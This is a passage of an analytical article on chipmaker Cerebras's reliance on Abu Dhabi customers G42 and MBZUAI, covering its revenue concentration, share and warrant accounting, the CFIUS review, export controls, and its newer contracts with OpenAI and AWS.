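| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4M | $21.3M (11%) | $121.8M (63%) | $143.1M (74%) | $50.3M |

In the quarterly report, Cerebras calls its two largest customers A and B. Customer A is evidently MBZUAI, because it accounted for 78 per cent of what customers owed Cerebras at the end of 2025, and the 2026 prospectus gives MBZUAI's share on that date as 77.9 per cent. Customer B is a related party of A, so it must be G42.

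Cerebras's revenue grew in 2023 only because of G42's purchases. All other customers together accounted for about $13.4 million in revenue that year, roughly half of the company's 2022 total. These figures support the founders' statement in the 2026 prospectus that their early computers "struggled to find a home".

The two Abu Dhabi customers also account for about $192 million of the $220 million rise in revenue in 2025. The true amount may be a little lower, because the table may count some 2024 purchases by MBZUAI under other customers. G42 and MBZUAI are related parties, which means that one can control or strongly influence the other, or that someone else has that power over both. A change of policy in Abu Dhabi could therefore affect both at once, so their combined 86 per cent of revenue is a better measure of Cerebras's dependence in 2025 than G42's 24 per cent.

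### How much of this was Condor Galaxy 3

Cerebras does not appear to itemise CG-3 in its filings, but its revenue puts an upper limit on the machine's price. Cerebras earned $104.3 million from hardware in the first half of 2024. G42 paid 97 per cent of that, or about $101 million, according to *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*, a note from the investor research site Sacra. If Cerebras booked all 64 of CG-3's computers in those six months, G42 paid at most $1.6 million for each.

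The $1.6 million figure assumes that Cerebras booked the sales by the end of June 2024. Cerebras usually books a hardware sale when it ships or delivers the equipment, so this holds if the computers reached Dallas by then, as promised. If some arrived later in the year, the only firm upper limit on the price is $3.9 million per computer, based on G42's total spending in 2024. The price could also be well below $1.6 million, since G42 may have been paying for part of CG-2 in the same months.

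The lower ceiling is close to what G42 paid per computer for CG-1, as expected if the CS-3 costs the same as the CS-2. It conflicts with the outside estimate of at least $2 million per chip that DCD reported, unless Cerebras booked part of CG-3 later.

### The contracts of 2024

G42 later made two much larger purchase commitments, of $300 million and $1.43 billion, which Cerebras disclosed in its September 2024 prospectus. The second was 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue.

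G42 paid for some of its orders in advance, which helps a small hardware company that has to buy wafers and parts long before it can deliver a computer. Cerebras held $354.5 million in customer deposits at the end of 2025, though it did not break the sum down by customer. G42 also got volume discounts, which Sacra links to Cerebras's lower profit margins in early 2024.

From July 2024 to March 2026, Cerebras booked about $271 million in revenue from G42 and $438 million from MBZUAI, together about half of the $1.43 billion commitment. The orders may run for several more years, and revenue can lag well behind payment. MBZUAI may also have taken over some of what G42 had promised to buy, which would explain why G42's share of revenue fell so sharply as MBZUAI's rose.

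### How G42's shares turned a loss into a profit

In the 2024 agreements, G42 also agreed to buy more of Cerebras, paying $335 million for about 22.9 million new shares at a fixed price of $14.66 each.

A promise to sell shares at a fixed price becomes more expensive as the company becomes more valuable. If the shares are worth $32, for example, selling 22.9 million of them at $14.66 means giving up about $400 million. Accounting rules required Cerebras to record the promise as a liability and to report each increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. The loss in 2024 was $401.3 million. In 2025 the agreement ended, the liability disappeared, and Cerebras recorded a gain of $363.3 million.

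These entries dominate the reported results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported net result | loss of $481.6M | profit of $237.8M |
| Effect of the share agreement | loss of $401.3M | gain of $363.3M |
| Result without it | loss of $80.3M | loss of $125.5M |

Cerebras's first reported annual profit after its G42 contracts came from the share agreement, not from selling computers. Excluding that agreement, its loss grew by more than half while revenue rose 76 per cent.

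Cerebras's share counts suggest that G42 never bought the 22.9 million shares. Cerebras instead gave G42 two warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, in this case one cent each. The first, issued in December 2025, covered 1.86 million shares, and the second, issued in April 2026, covered 1.66 million. G42 exercised both in full. Cerebras valued the warrants at about $302 million when it issued them. When the company listed a month after the second warrant, the shares were worth $650 million at the listing price.

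Cerebras accounts for these warrants as a customer discount. It will gradually subtract their value from revenue as it makes the related sales, which could take until October 2031. Cerebras apparently expects, or at least wants, to keep doing business with G42.

### The security review and the two listings

G42's shareholding also delayed Cerebras's plans to go public. Cerebras submitted a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) to the US securities regulator in June 2024 and filed the public version in September. By then the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, was examining G42's planned share purchase. American officials had worried about G42's past dealings with Chinese technology companies, including Huawei.

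CFIUS cleared G42's investment in Cerebras in March 2025, according to the news site 7wData. The decision concerned G42's stake, not its orders for computers. The shares G42 has since received through its warrants carry no votes.

Cerebras withdrew the listing in October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* attributes the withdrawal to the company's ties with G42. That can only be part of the explanation, because CFIUS had given its approval about six months earlier. The review had delayed Cerebras, and its prospectus was a year old. The company also needed a listing less, because it raised nearly $1.1 billion from private investors at about $36 a share between April and December 2025.

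The share price rose quickly after that. Private investors paid $89.02 a share in January 2026, and the public paid $185 when Cerebras listed in May. The company sold 34.5 million shares and received about $6.2 billion after costs, more than twelve times its revenue for 2025.

### Export controls and a machine that stays in Texas

CFIUS reviews foreign ownership of American companies. The Commerce Department separately controls exports of American technology, and its October 2023 rules require a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to the United Arab Emirates.

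The main test in those rules multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of dense operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. The WSE-3 performs about 15,600 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 250,000, more than 50 times the threshold. Even the lowest estimate of its dense speed gives a score of 200,000.

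CG-3 did not need such a licence because Cerebras was not sending it abroad. The Commerce Department has generally not treated remote use of a computer as an export, so an engineer in Abu Dhabi can run a training job on the 64 machines in Dallas, although Cerebras would need a licence to ship those machines to Abu Dhabi. However, American companies may not knowingly support foreign weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and in May 2025 the department warned cloud providers that training an AI model for such a purpose could require a licence.

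This distinction is open to question because a customer who wants a trained model may not care where the chips are. The argument for it is that a machine on American soil is easier to watch and to switch off. Members of Congress have proposed extending export controls to remote access, and such a law could affect G42's use of CG-3 even if the machine stays in Dallas.

Cerebras's revenue by region is a poor guide to how much hardware it has shipped to the Emirates, because the company sorts sales by the customer's billing address and seems to have billed G42 mostly in the United States. In the first quarter of 2025, G42's purchases were about $64 million, but all revenue billed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa was only $24.6 million, close to MBZUAI's purchases. A year later the region's total was $123.2 million, again nearly all from MBZUAI. Some or all of the university's computers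 could still be in the United States, even though it is billed in the region.

### Whether OpenAI and AWS have reduced the dependence

Cerebras can fairly defend its heavy reliance on G42, because a new chip company needs a first large order. Cerebras acknowledges in its 2026 prospectus that customer prepayments and loans helped fund its expansion. Without G42, it might not have survived long enough to attract other customers.

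Cerebras also has new customers. In December 2025 OpenAI signed a contract for 750 megawatts of inference capacity, worth more than $20 billion by Cerebras's account. Cerebras expects to deliver it between 2026 and 2028, and OpenAI may order another 1,250 megawatts by 2030. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, agreed preliminary terms in March 2026 to put Cerebras computers in its own data centres, and the companies had signed a definitive agreement by Cerebras's June earnings call (MarketBeat, 2026). The founders' letter in the May prospectus mentions OpenAI and AWS but not G42 or MBZUAI, which together had supplied 86 per cent of the previous year's revenue.

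Results for the first quarter of 2026 only modestly support this answer. OpenAI brought in $16.9 million, or 9 per cent of revenue, compared with 74 per cent from the two Abu Dhabi customers, G42 and MBZUAI. But sales to all other customers also grew, from about $12 million to $33 million in a year.

Second-quarter revenue was lower, at $180.1 million, and Associated Press' *Cerebras* (2026) reports a loss of $450.5 million. Much of that loss probably came from employee share awards that vested when the company went public, since the adjusted loss was 4 cents a share, compared with a reported $2.98. Cerebras (2026) emphasised that its inference cloud business had nearly quadrupled.

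The third quarter, the latest available, has the best evidence of a real change. Revenue was $210.8 million, up 55 per cent from a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from cloud and other services rose to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Cloud and other services made up two-thirds of revenue, up from less than a third a year earlier.

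Abu Dhabi had mostly been buying hardware, while OpenAI's first capacity comes through Cerebras's cloud. If G42 and MBZUAI bought all the hardware in the third quarter and nothing else, they accounted for a third of revenue. Their share could be higher because they also buy services. In the first quarter, they spent at least $32 million more than Cerebras's entire hardware revenue. But to keep their 74 per cent share in the third quarter, they would have had to spend at least $87 million on cloud and services. That is possible but unlikely, so Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi has probably fallen a good deal.

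Cerebras may still depend just as heavily on a single customer. At the end of March 2026, it had $25.0 billion of contracted revenue still to come. If that total includes most of the more than $20 billion from OpenAI, OpenAI accounts for around 80 per cent of it, much the same as G42's share of revenue in 2023 and 2024. AWS will not reduce this dependence soon, as Cerebras expects its first revenue from a large cloud company in mid-2027, according to a transcript of its second-quarter earnings call (Webull, 2026).

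The OpenAI contract also resembles the G42 arrangement, on a larger scale. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion to help build the capacity it had ordered. OpenAI also received a warrant for up to 33.4 million nearly free shares, more than nine times as many as G42 got through its two warrants. Most of those shares depend on Cerebras delivering capacity and on other milestones. OpenAI can end some or all of the contract if Cerebras misses delivery dates. The contract also bars Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's named competitors, which makes it harder for Cerebras to find other customers of the same size.

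Cerebras has continued to sign new customers. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* that Cerebras's shares rose 17 per cent in November after the third-quarter results and a deal with Microsoft. But Prior (2026) reported in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that by 5 December worries about OpenAI's spending were outweighing even the new partnership with Nvidia.
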